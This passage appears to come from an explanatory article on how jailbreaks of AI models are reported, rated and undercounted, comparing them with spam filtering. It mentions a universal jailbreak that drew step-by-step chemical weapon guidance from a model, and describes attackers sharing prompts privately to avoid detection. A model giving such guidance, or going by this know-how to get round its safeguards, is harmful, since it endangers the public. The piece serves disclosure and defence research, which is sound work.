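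Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper e-mailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. Google prefers that users report jailbreaks through the feedback buttons in its products, and argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that the buttons don't let users describe a method, and that developers can sometimes block a whole class of attacks after seeing a few examples.

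Both want an independent body, like the one software security has had since 1988, to receive reports, grade them, alert every affected company and let researchers publish after a fix. They would benefit from this system, because both find jailbreaks professionally and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. However, their factual claims are easy to check against the companies' published rules.

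The Fable 5 episode led Anthropic to open a channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks. Anyone can use it without a secrecy agreement, but it doesn't pay for reports. Anthropic also began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many different tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A technique that only reproduces what Haiku 4.5 can do would score low for capability, however simple it is to use.

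More user reports do not always improve a filter. Guillion and Graham-Cumming showed that when a POPFile user reclassified three padded messages as spam, the filter could learn to treat the padding words as signs of spam. The filter then blocked an ordinary e-mail that contained those words.

Attackers also learn from feedback. Graham-Cumming argued that a spam filter's owner can defeat active attacks by giving the spammer no sign of whether a message arrived, for instance by blocking remote images and error messages. A chatbot's owner cannot do this, because users have to see the chatbot's answers, so anyone who tries a jailbreak sees at once whether it worked. The owner can only limit the number of attempts, by closing accounts that make too many suspicious requests.

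### Attacks that nobody recorded

Field data mostly cover the attacks that somebody noticed, and crude attacks are easier to notice. Suppose 90 crude attacks and 10 careful ones get past a filter, and investigators later discover half of the crude ones but only one in ten of the careful ones. Their records will show 45 crude attacks and one careful one, so careful attacks will make up about 2% of the record even though they were 10% of the total. The finding that real attackers do not compute gradients could partly reflect this undercounting, though simple methods were enough for thousands of phishing sites.

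Spam researchers reduced this bias by using spam traps, addresses that no real person uses, so that everything sent there is spam whether or not a filter would catch it. The security company Kaspersky (2006) analysed 300,000 to 500,000 spam messages a day from traps, samples of e-mail traffic and other sources. Traps still miss spam aimed at particular people. Much of the long-term evidence also comes from a single collection, the Spam Archive. Pu and Webb used it, as did Calais Guerra and colleagues, and Wang, Irani and Pu later used it in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*.

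Jailbreaks have no equivalent of a spam trap, because attackers send them to the model they want to break. Shen and colleagues could collect only prompts that people chose to share, and some Discord users asked others not to repost theirs in public, to avoid detection. One group of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Prompts the researchers never found may have lasted longer than those they collected, since developers could not find them either.

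Secrecy agreements hide other successes. Anthropic's June 30 statement that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 could cover only jailbreaks the company knew about. Information about criminals' use of jailbreaks is even scarcer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in attacks, but neither report gives a success rate to compare with red-team results.
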